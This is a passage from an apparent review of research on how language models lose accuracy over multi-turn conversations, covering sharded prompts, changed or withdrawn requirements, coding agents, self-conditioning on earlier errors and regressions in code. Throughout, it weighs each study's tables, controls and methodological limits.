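To see whether the number of pieces matters, Laban and colleagues split each of 31 prompts into two pieces, then three, and so on up to eight, and ran every version on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with just two pieces, and splitting the prompts further made no major difference.

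This fits the idea that the trouble starts when the model answers with incomplete information, since even a two-piece conversation gives it one chance to do that. The translation test, where the model had nothing to guess and scores didn't fall, is also consistent with this idea. At least with these two models, the salon owner gains little by putting most of the details in the first message and one more in the second.

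Another obvious suspect is the randomness with which a model chooses its words. A setting called temperature controls it, and at 0 the model nearly always picks the most probable next word. If randomness were the problem, a temperature of 0 should fix it. The researchers measured unreliability at different settings, for the model and for the simulated user:

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini at 1.0 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 | GPT-4o at 1.0 | GPT-4o at 0 |
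|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| One piece per turn, user at 1.0 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| One piece per turn, user at 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Lowering the temperature removes most of the variation in answers when the whole task is given in a single message. In a conversation, it reduces the variation only slightly for GPT-4o and not at all for GPT-4o-mini unless the simulated user's temperature is lowered too. Even with both at 0, about 30 points of variation remain, because in practice a model at temperature 0 doesn't always produce the same text.

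The researchers attribute the lower reliability to small differences that compound. One different word in an early reply can lead to a different follow-up, and then to a different program. If each reply had a 10% chance of taking the conversation off its usual course, about 41% of five-turn conversations would go off course, compared with 10% of single-turn ones.

The last two rows of the table also show that some of the unreliability comes from the simulated user. With GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1.0, setting the user's temperature to 0 lowers unreliability from 49.8 to 38.5 without changing the model under test. This part of the variation isn't purely a property of the model, though it isn't unrealistic, since real users also phrase things differently from one occasion to the next.

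### What the simulated user leaves out

Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem in real conversations. Their simulated user states the goal clearly in the first message, never contradicts itself, and always supplies every detail in the end. Real users can misunderstand a term, forget to mention something, or give up.

But the test is harder than ordinary use in some ways. Few people would reveal a task in the smallest possible pieces, one per message, without mentioning that there is more to come. The experiment with two to eight pieces partly addresses this objection, since larger pieces didn't help much. It doesn't cover a user who says "ask me whatever you need before you start", because the researchers wanted to measure the models' default behaviour.

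A more serious limit is that the test ends once the model has replied to the last detail. The model therefore writes only one reply with all the information, and nobody has told it that its earlier answers were wrong. The salon owner would try the program, find that it accepts bookings on a Monday, and complain. The paper's claim that models "get lost and do not recover" is therefore too strong. The experiment shows that they often fail to correct themselves in a single reply when nobody points out a mistake, but it does not test what they do after a complaint.

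All six tasks are also analytical and in English. Someone writing a poem or speech with a model may have no fixed answer in mind, so an early draft based on guesses could be useful to them.

### Rules, tools and reservations

In sharded conversations, the model has to assemble an answer from many details. Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested three simpler abilities: following a rule, choosing the right tool, and keeping track of a restaurant reservation. GPT-5 wrote about 100 single-message and 100 multi-turn test cases for each. The paper was published in March 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, so it adds evidence on more tasks but not on newer models.

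In the rule test, the user starts by asking for answers of at most five sentences, chats about other things, then asks about something that invites a long answer, such as the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. In the tool test, the user jumps between topics and the model has to route each request to one of six tools, such as weather, news or stock prices. In the reservation test, the model has to report the final date, time and number of people after small talk, changes of mind, or mentions of other people's bookings.

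These are the percentages of correct answers, first in a single message and then in conversation, for six of the nine models:

| Model | Five-sentence rule | Choice of tool | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 → 89 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 89 |
| GPT-4o | 96 → 63 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 → 24 | 100 → 93 | 96 → 84 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92 → 33 | 100 → 98 | 92 → 79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 → 54 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 89 |
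| Ministral-8B | 27 → 11 | 99 → 37 | 100 → 88 |

Across all nine models, accuracy fell from 76% to 40% on the rule, from almost 100% to 76% on tools, and from 98% to 92% on reservations. Accuracy fell least on reservations even though users kept changing them. This is consistent with Laban and colleagues' suggestion that models do better when they only have to pick something out of the conversation than when they have to write something new. A reservation has three short fields, and changing one doesn't affect the others.

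In some cases, the large drop on the five-sentence rule may come from a reasonable reading of the request. The rule clearly applies when it is in the same message as the question. But if the user asks for the "entire" history of an empire ten turns after giving the rule, they could seem to have changed their mind, and a model that writes thirteen sentences may have judged that they now want a longer answer.

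Conversation length alone didn't explain the failures. Accuracy on the rule was 40% in conversations of five turns, 15% in those of eight and 25% in those of eleven. Myung also mentions a peak of 96% at ten turns, but that was on the tool test. The number of tools mattered more. Accuracy fell from 98% with two tools to 64% with five, then rose to 71% with six.

The reservation scores may be unreliable because GPT-5 wrote both the conversations and the answer key, and people checked only a sample. In the paper's only printed example, a user books for 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm. The paper lists 6 pm as the correct answer and 7 pm as the model's error, so either the columns are swapped or the answer key is wrong.

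### Do newer models still lose reliability?

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They scored this from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as strong as in the original paper) and called a finding expired if it scored 0.2 or below.

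By this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Queen and Zou list the one on multi-turn instructions among the weakened findings and group it with other structural limits, such as the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned that A is B fails to work out that B is A.

"Weakened" covers a wide range. On this scale, a 39% loss could shrink to 10% and still count as weakened, because the cutoff is a fifth of the original loss, or about 8%. The verdict also describes the trend across models, and any one model can differ greatly from it.

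Other recent results are just as uneven. GPT-5.2 lost nearly half its score in the *Intent Mismatch* study, more than the 2025 models lost on average. The ten models that Handa and Azad tested without documents lost only about a sixth of theirs. These studies use different tasks and scoring, so the figures don't form a trend, but they show that large losses still occur in models newer than those of early 2025.

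One finding that no longer held in the retest was that models have difficulty finding facts in the middle of a long text. Laban and colleagues had linked the neglect of middle turns to this weakness. If models have largely overcome it but some of the loss in conversation remains, neglect of middle turns is unlikely to explain the rest.

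## What happens when the user changes or withdraws a requirement?

In the sharded conversations, everything the user said stayed true to the end. Three studies published between July and September 2026 tested what happens when users change their minds. Accuracy falls, but for most of the stronger models a single change or withdrawal lowers it by only a few percentage points. Spreading the task over several turns, or switching to a different task partway through, usually lowers their accuracy much more.

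### A proposal that the user drops

For *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues built the Intent-Eval benchmark from 414 of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. The benchmark has 103 arithmetic problems, 100 Python functions to write, 107 database queries, and 104 tasks that involve calling software functions.

In one of the arithmetic problems, a chef buys 4 bags of onions that weigh 50 pounds each, at $1.50 a pound, and so spends $300. The user asks how much the chef spent and then gives the number of bags. From there the conversation takes one of four courses:

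- Uninterrupted: the user goes straight on to the weight and the price.
- Neutral: the user first asks two questions about the bags, such as how their number enters the calculation.
- Rejected: the user suggests that the chef bought 2 bags, and in the next message tells the model to ignore the idea. The answer is still $300.
- Accepted: the user makes the same suggestion and then adopts it, so the answer becomes $150.

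The weight and the price follow in every version, and only the last reply counts. These are the average scores of eight models, in percent, calculated from the scores that the researchers give for each model:

| Domain | One message | Uninterrupted | Neutral questions | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| Python functions | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.0 |
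| Database queries | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 31.8 |
| Calling software functions | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 40.9 |
| All tasks | 91.7 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 47.4 |

Spreading the task over multiple turns lowers the score by 36.30 points, by far the largest drop. Neutral questions lower it by another 4.43 points. Compared with the uninterrupted conversation, a rejected proposal lowers the score by 8.06 points and an accepted one by 5.55.

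The neutral version is the better comparison for the last two because it also adds two user messages and two replies. Compared with it, performance drops by 3.63 points when a proposal is rejected and by 1.12 when one is accepted. More than half of the apparent drop therefore comes from interrupting the conversation at all.

About two thirds of that interruption effect comes from the Python tasks, and most of that share comes from three of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% in the uninterrupted conversations, 58% when the user asked neutral questions about the function's name, and 81% when the user proposed a new name and then dropped it. Withdrawn requirements can't explain the drop to 58%, because the user withdrew nothing in those conversations. Perhaps the questions led the model to pick a different name, which the tests would reject, but that is a guess.

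The averages also don't show how much the models differed. After a rejected proposal, the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, fell by 19 points, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by about 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by about 2. GPT-5.6 Luna was an exception among the stronger models, with a drop of 9 points.

### Does it take a conversation?

Chen and colleagues also put the proposal and the decision into a single message, after the complete task. A rejected proposal lowered the average from 91.7% to 84.2%, almost as big a drop as in conversation. When the prompt gave the old value, a proposal to change it and an acceptance, the models scored 85.1%. They scored 90.9% when the prompt stated only the new value, so the revised tasks were not harder in themselves.

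So the difficulty doesn't depend on a long history or on the model's own earlier replies. But most of the loss again comes from small models. A rejected proposal lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by 19 and 20 points, and that of Claude Sonnet 5 by 2.

The wording of these prompts may contribute to the errors. After the full onion problem, the user announces a "last minute thought", states that the chef bought 2 bags of onions, and agrees to the change. People don't usually revise the facts of a word problem this way, and a reader could think the chef bought 2 bags in addition to the original 4.

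### How often does withdrawn content turn up in the errors?

The researchers call the failure "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, meaning that a model treats something as a requirement because it appears in the conversation. In one example, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus and then rejects the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna calculated with $0.90 anyway and answered $8.

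Across ten models, 748 tasks that a model got right in the uninterrupted conversation went wrong after a rejected proposal, and 446 of the wrong replies (59.6%) contained the rejected content. After an accepted proposal, 649 tasks went wrong in this way, and 201 of the replies (31.0%) contained the old requirement. Both shares were higher in arithmetic, at 67.7% and 47.9%.

This is reasonable evidence that withdrawn content causes some of the errors, but the percentages are more precise than the evidence supports. The automatic check covers the whole reply, including explanations and code comments. A wrong reply that mentions the 2 bags only to say they no longer apply would still count, even if the error had another cause. The natural comparison is with how often correct replies also contain the withdrawn content.

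Some of the 748 errors are probably also due to chance. The published scores imply that, after a rejected proposal, the same ten models got about 345 tasks right that they had got wrong without one. A rejected proposal seems unlikely to help with a task, so most of those gains are probably ordinary variation between runs, and a similar number of the new errors may be too.

Changing one's mind repeatedly does more harm than changing it once, at least with smaller models. On 372 tasks, four open models averaged 47.6% in uninterrupted conversations, 32.2% after one rejected proposal and 26.8% after four different rejected proposals. Four rounds of neutral questions lowered the average only to 39.5%.

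### The simulated user and the size of the changes

In Intent-Eval, a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, plays the user and rewords the details of each task. The proposals, decisions and neutral questions are written in advance. Chen and colleagues inspected 500 conversations and found that 2,284 of the 2,317 messages meant to convey a detail (98.6%) did so properly. The 33 failures affected at most 7% of the conversations, too few to explain a loss of 36 points, and such errors should be about equally common in all four versions.

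A more important limit is that only one requirement changes in each task, and the kind of change differs by domain. In the arithmetic tasks, a number changes, so the model has to redo the calculation. In the database queries, a condition usually changes, such as an age limit that goes from 30 to 32. In the Python tasks, only the function's name ever changes, and the computation stays the same.

This makes the good results in code less impressive than they look. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed at 85% or higher in all four versions of the Python conversations, but neither had to change what its program did. Even so, one model fell from 99% to 44% when the user accepted a new name. That drop accounts for more than half of the average loss in that column.

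### Why do database scores stop near 40%?

Five of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, got 45 or 46 of the 107 database queries right in the uninterrupted conversations. The same five scored between 92% and 99% when the whole task came in one message. In code, the eight models ranged from 25% to 99%. Llama-3.1-8B came first in calling software functions, with 56%, although it was the weakest model on the other three tasks.

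When models of such different ability score almost the same, the test may be limiting their scores. Perhaps some conversations leave out something needed to answer the query, or the grader requires a form of answer that models don't naturally give at the end of a chat.

Missing information can explain only part of the drop in scores. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained one of the models, Gemma-4-26B, on similar conversations, and its database score rose from 42% to 64%. At least 69 of the 107 conversations must therefore contain enough information to answer correctly. Models trained mainly on arithmetic conversations also recovered most of their losses on database queries and function calls.

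Training could teach a model to keep track of requirements, or it could teach the model what the grader accepts. The second possibility is harder to rule out. The function-calling tasks require bare calls, so a model could fail them just by adding an explanation. Gemma's score on these tasks rose from 40% to 83% with training. Until someone reads the strong models' failed replies and sorts them by cause, the low scores in these two domains are weak evidence that models lose track of what users want.

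### Six changes in one conversation

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took existing problems with known answers and invented conversations that lead up to them. For example, the user might first give a wrong value and later correct it. The final request matches the original problem, so the original grader still works.

In their conversations, the user adds details, revises earlier ones, and switches to related tasks. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. In the main experiment, each kind of change occurs twice, for a total of six changes over up to seven turns.

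The problems include 200 from grade-school arithmetic, 100 from database querying, 100 from searching a collection of documents, and 50 from software repair. The software repair problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests. For these, the model works as an agent that reads and edits a project's files through software tools, and it succeeds if its changes pass the project's own tests.

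The researchers also tried each kind of change separately. These are the scores of GPT 5.5, in percent:

| Conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two details added | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

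With all six changes, GPT 5.5 lost 18.5 points in arithmetic and 6 in software repair. The arithmetic loss is clearly real, since it means 37 more wrong answers out of 200, but the software repair loss is only 3 tasks out of 50. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six combinations of model and agent software ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings. The scores of identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Chance variation is about three times as large with 50 tasks as with 500, so a 6-point drop for one model is weak evidence of a real loss.

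Revising details did almost no harm. GPT 5.5 lost between 2 and 4 points in three areas and gained 4 in software repair, and all of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Switching tasks caused most of the damage in arithmetic and database queries. In search, the score was lowest when details were only added, even compared with making all six changes together, which again suggests a lot of noise.

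Adding turns without adding changes didn't lower accuracy either. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in four-turn arithmetic conversations with one change of each kind, and 87.5% when repeated messages stretched them to seven turns. It scored 82.0% when the seven turns contained six changes.

### Did the models lose the goal, or was it unclear?

A user can switch tasks in very few words. In one database conversation, the user says, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The user doesn't repeat the earlier conditions, so the model has to infer that it should still include only customers who are women born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov.

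Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 at the end of each turn to state what the user currently wanted, and a second model judged its answers. GPT 5.1 was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two task switches. The difference supports their view that models lose track of the goal when the task changes.

But unclear messages would produce the same result. GPT 5.1 both wrote and checked the invented parts of the conversations. With all six changes, the nine models tested scored between 73.5% and 83.0% in arithmetic, and GPT 5.5 did slightly worse than GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2. This slightly resembles the database scores in Intent-Eval, where stronger models did no better. If people reading the same conversations also disagreed about the final question in a tenth of cases, ambiguity would explain much of the loss.

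The two studies also found different losses from filling in, although both take their arithmetic problems from GSM8K. GPT 5.5 lost 3 points when the user added two details over later turns. In Intent-Eval, where the details came one at a time, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 30. The design of the conversations may explain the difference. Tack and colleagues gave the details in fewer, larger pieces and built most user messages from templates that preserve every value exactly. Chen and colleagues revealed one small piece per turn, reworded by a simulated user in a hurry, and capped each reply at 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words), including any reasoning. The 36-point loss therefore depends on the user's behavior and the test setup as well as the model.

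### Why three models scored zero

In software repair, the six changes reduced three models' scores to zero, from 72% for GPT 5.1, 84% for Grok 4.20 and 56% for Mistral Large 3. Tack and colleagues attribute this drop to a limit on tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a test. An agent could make 100 calls per turn, and models such as GPT 5.1 used them all without finishing.

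The zeros measure how economically an agent works under the limit on calls per turn, and they don't show that it misunderstood the user. GPT 5.1 still repaired 62% of the programs when the user only revised details and 50% when the user only added them, but it scored zero in every version where the user switched tasks. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 72% and 76% after the researchers doubled their limit to 200 calls per turn, because those two ran into it more readily. The three models that scored zero might have done much better with the same allowance.

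Fewer than 4% of the agents' calls in a turn ran code or applied an edit, and the rest searched, listed or displayed files. Because the agents rarely ran their programs, they got little benefit from being able to do so. The software repair results are therefore a poor test of whether execution feedback protects a model when a user changes their mind.

### Coding agents given the same request in different ways

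In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the final request fixed and varied only how the user arrived at it. They chose five changes that developers had made to public software projects and wrote several message histories for each, all ending with the same active requirements.

One task, from the Tracecat project, concerns how a program looks up secrets such as passwords. The program must raise an error if a required secret is missing, and return a default value or nothing if an optional one is missing. The direct version of the conversation history states both rules once. Another history asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it with the two rules. The others repeat the rules, split them over several messages, or include a temporary requirement that the user later cancels. Without seeing the answer key, two reviewers identified the correct final requirements in all 25 histories.

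Seven models worked on the tasks, each with two different sets of agent software and three times per history. The agent saw the whole history before it started, so it never had to undo code that it had written for a requirement the user later dropped. The average success rates were:

| History | Success rate (%) | Failures among 100 blocks where the direct request succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 78.8 | none, by selection |
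| Same rules repeated | 75.8 | 19 |
| Rules split over messages | 77.7 | 11 |
| Old rule replaced | 81.1 | 8 |
| Temporary rule cancelled | 80.3 | 13 |

The four indirect histories average 78.7%, practically the same as the direct request. The last column measures consistency within blocks of five runs, one per history, that share the same task, model, agent software and repeat number. The agent succeeded with the direct request in 100 complete blocks, and in 35 of those it failed with at least one of the other histories.

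### How much of this is ordinary variation?

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time whatever the history, the chance of at least one failure in four further runs is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

which is almost exactly what Wu and colleagues found. Their own figures allow a similar calculation. The four histories produced 51 failures in 400 runs, or about 13%. If those failures had fallen at random, about 42 of the 100 blocks would have had at least one. The actual number is lower because some blocks failed several times.

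Bjarnason and colleagues repeated each task with an identical request, so their results offer an outside comparison. One agent succeeded in 63.5% of single runs and solved 49.1% of tasks in all of five runs, so about 23% of its successes would be followed by at least one failure in four more attempts. For a weaker agent, with rates of 34.4% and 15.5%, the figure is 55%. The 35% in *SpecPath* lies between the two. The comparison is only rough because the tasks and models differ, but it shows that identical requests can produce this much inconsistency.

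*SpecPath* includes two controls. Rewording the direct request changed the success rate by −3.1 points (95% interval −10.9 to +5.6), and adding neutral messages to match the length of the longer histories changed it by −4.0 points (−8.1 to +0.1). Both controls lowered the average success rate by more than replacing or cancelling a rule did, though both intervals include zero.

The controls compare averages, so they can't separate the effect of the history from chance in the 35 blocks, as the researchers point out. Doing so would require a block of five identical direct requests, which the experiment lacked. Part of this comparison is still possible because each agent attempted the direct request three times. If the direct request fails about 13% of the time when repeated after a success, the history made no difference.

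The failures also suggest that withdrawn requirements don't cause a special problem. Repeating the same rules led to the most failures (19), and replacing an old rule led to the fewest (8). The two histories in which the user had a change of mind had 21 failures in total, while the two without one had 30. The ranking shifted from one run to the next, so these results aren't evidence that revision helps, but they show no sign that it hurts.

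The results also call for caution because only 127 of the 210 possible blocks were complete, and five tasks are too few to represent software work in general. The incomplete blocks were mostly due to failures at model providers and faulty records. Time limits mattered here too. When the researchers reran 41 timed-out attempts with a limit of 40 minutes instead of 20, 26 of the 32 scorable attempts succeeded.

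The inconsistency still matters to people using such an agent, because they can't count on it to succeed again after it succeeds once. But most of the inconsistency is most likely the same unreliability that appears when the user makes a single, complete request.

### Is code different from other domains?

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the user revised or withdrew a requirement in each of the three studies. Chen and colleagues' figures are averages over eight models, measured against the uninterrupted conversation. Tack and colleagues' figures are for GPT 5.5, and Wu and colleagues' are averages over all their agents. Both are measured against a direct request.

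| Domain | Chen: change rejected | Chen: change accepted | Tack: two revisions | Tack: all six changes | Wu: rule replaced or cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −11.0 | −6.8 | −2.0 | −18.5 | |
| Database queries | −6.9 | −2.0 | −3 | −9 | |
| Calling software functions | −4.7 | −3.7 | | | |
| Document search | | | −4 | −8 | |
| Writing Python functions | −9.8 | −10.0 | | | |
| Repairing or extending software | | | +4 | −6 | +1.9 |

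Models do not handle revised requirements consistently better in code than in other domains. Revisions did no measurable harm to agents working on existing software, but they did little harm to GPT 5.5 in the other domains either. In Intent-Eval, a user's change of mind lowered the eight models' performance about as much in Python as in arithmetic.

Code does stand out when the user fills in details over several turns. This lowered the Intent-Eval models' scores by 12 points in Python, 30 in arithmetic and around 50 in database queries and function calls. The 15 older models that Laban and colleagues tested averaged 50.6 in Python and 35.6 in database queries when details came one per turn. The Intent-Eval models average 74.8 and 38.7 on tasks from the same sets, even though only their last reply counts. The groups of models aren't matched, but this fits the suggestion by Chen and colleagues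 that recent work on conversational coding has made models more robust in coding but not in other domains.

The ability to check an answer can't be the whole explanation. Graders can verify every task in these studies automatically, and a model with the right tools could run a database query as easily as a Python function. The models in Intent-Eval only wrote the code and got no test results back, yet four of them scored 88% or more in the uninterrupted Python conversations.

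Strong models also seem able to drop a simple requirement from a program. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, had users request extra helper functions in a Python program and later withdraw one of them. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of programs when there were two such requests and in 40.3% when there were eight, sometimes after writing in a comment that it had removed the function. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never included the withdrawn function in about 600 programs each.

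However, those functions were empty, and the model wrote its only program after the withdrawal. When the salon owner drops the deposit, the model may have to change existing code for the booking form, the payment records and the cancellation rules, which is much harder than removing an empty function or changing a name. Software repair in the study by Tack and colleagues comes closest to that situation, but its 50 tasks are too few to show whether strong models handle it well.

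## How do early errors carry over into later turns?

An error can reach later turns because it stays in the transcript, which the model reads at every turn. If the conversation is about a program, the error also stays in the code until someone removes it, and it causes problems there whether or not the model notices it.

The effect of the transcript is easiest to measure on a task so simple that a model should hardly ever fail, such as addition, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues used in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

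### A hundred turns of addition

The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early error doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

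Of seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy fell as the conversation went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce the same figure.

Accuracy could fall over a conversation because the text grows longer or because the model's earlier mistakes lead to more. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the past answers are correct, any loss since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors are causing the additional loss.

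Models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, and less accurate still when it did. Three much larger models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) had almost no trouble with length, but their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to continue a text in the most likely way, which lets them pick up a pattern from a few correct examples but also from wrong sums.

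This is good evidence that self-conditioning exists, because the questions and the length stayed the same and only the errors changed. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because the share of wrong answers in the histories went as high as 100% and no user ever objected, whereas the salon owner would probably complain after the second faulty draft.

By contrast, when the Qwen3 models could reason before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many earlier answers were wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than likely continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts afresh each time. The reasoning they inspected didn't refer to earlier answers.

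That was possible because the user's messages contain everything the model needs to work out the total from scratch. A model that has to repair a program it wrote six turns ago can't ignore its earlier answers in the same way.

Simpler remedies were less effective. Prompting the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking Gemma 3 to recheck its total at each turn helped early on, but the extra text filled its context window sooner. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped, though this works only when the model doesn't need the older ones.

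### Reasoning models in 2026

Newer experiments suggest that reasoning reduces self-conditioning but doesn't always remove it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, with and without failed attempts in the prompt. The failed attempts lowered accuracy, more in smaller open models than in frontier models. The new solutions also resembled the failed attempts in structure, and labelling the attempts as incorrect generally didn't prevent this.

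The difference from the addition task probably comes from what the model sees. A wrong total is a single number that is easy to ignore and of little use for the next step, whereas a failed solution is a whole argument about the problem the model has to solve, and much of it may be correct. Asking a model to change a faulty draft is closer to the second case.

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after a conversation that already contained wrong answers. More than 75% of their wrong choices matched one already in the conversation. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, even incorrect ones.

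The 75% has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. With four options, three are wrong, so a wrong choice would match a single earlier error a third of the time by chance. If two different wrong options had already appeared in the conversation, a wrong choice would match one of them two thirds of the time. The result is therefore striking if there was one earlier error, but much less so if there were several different ones.

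### False citations that come back

As evidence that self-conditioning caused the rise in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues counted the false references from first replies that the same model cited again later, in the conversations about research questions:

| Model | False references at turn 1 | Cited again later | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5 |
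| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7 |

Altogether, 137 of 1,860 false references (about 7%) were repeated in a later turn, too few to show that repetition caused the whole rise. Suppose half of a model's references at turn 1 are false and 7% of those return at turn 2. If each reply contains 100 references, only 3 or 4 of those at turn 2 are repeated errors, so the model must also produce more than 46 new false references for the false share to exceed 50%. Most of the errors at turn 2 are therefore new and need another explanation.

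Not every repeat shows that the model copied from the transcript, either. A model with a garbled memory of a real paper might produce the same false reference in a new conversation on the same topic. But the count could also be too low. The judge checked only a sample of the claims, and if the researchers looked for repeats only within that sample, they missed some.

If repetition were the main cause, the table suggests that hallucinations should rise most steeply over turns in GPT-5.2 and least in DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone with the rates by turn could check this.

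Errors can also spread without being repeated. If a model misstates what a court decided, the simulated user may ask how later courts applied that decision, and any direct answer then builds on the mistake. *FoE* (2026) describes the same process within a single chain of reasoning, where one wrong value or assumption leads to several different errors later. Correcting a later error usually doesn't prevent new ones, but correcting the original does. If conversations work the same way, a count of repeated references would miss most of the harm and so couldn't demonstrate it. Self-conditioning therefore remains a plausible but untested explanation for the rise in HalluHard.

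### When requirements pile up in a program

Later replies had fewer hallucinations in HalluHard's coding conversations, where requests tended to get smaller. Results look very different when each request adds to a program that must still do everything it did before.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, tested six models on 542 short Python problems. For each problem, the model first wrote a function and then received the same seven follow-up requests. These asked it to reject invalid input, accept numbers written as text, store past results for reuse, add a new feature, turn the function into a class, keep logs and statistics, and finally speed up the algorithm. After every turn, the researchers ran the problem's original tests, adapted only for the switch to a class, so a drop in the pass rate means the model broke something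 that had worked.

These are the average percentages of tests passed:

| Turn | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-32B | DS-R1-Distill-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the function | 90.2 | 87.6 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| 2. Reject invalid input | 79.9 | 81.3 | 75.4 | 62.8 | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| 3. Accept numbers as text | 75.9 | 80.4 | 63.5 | 49.5 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
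| 4. Store past results | 75.1 | 78.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| 5. Add a feature | 75.1 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 63.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| 6. Turn into a class | 74.9 | 78.5 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 56.8 | 47.4 |
| 7. Add logs and statistics | 74.8 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 49.9 | 47.7 |
| 8. Speed up | 72.4 | 75.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 31.6 |

Every model did worse at turn 8 than at turn 1, with 40% to 73% of programs, depending on the model, passing fewer tests. Even among programs that passed every test at turn 1, 46% to 48% of those from the two strongest models and 82% of those from Llama failed at least one by turn 8.

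In GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama, the requests at turns 2 and 3 accounted for 60% to 80% of the total loss, and the next four requests together added only 1 to 5 points of loss. The type of request mattered much more than the length of the conversation. Checking and converting input changes what the function does with its arguments, while storing results or keeping logs mostly adds code around it.

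Four of the researchers sorted 384 failures by cause. Of the 336 that occurred after turn 1, a third came from new checks that rejected valid input, and another 30% came from new logic that contradicted the old. The model had forgotten an earlier requirement or some of its details in only 24%. Most of these later failures therefore came from combining old and new logic incorrectly rather than from forgetting.

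The requests themselves may cause some of the conflict. A function that counts the characters in "1234" would give a different result if it converted the text to a number first, and a model that followed the turn 3 request too literally would fail the original tests. This is still an error, because the user asks the model to preserve existing behaviour, but the fixed wording makes it more likely. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran each conversation only once.

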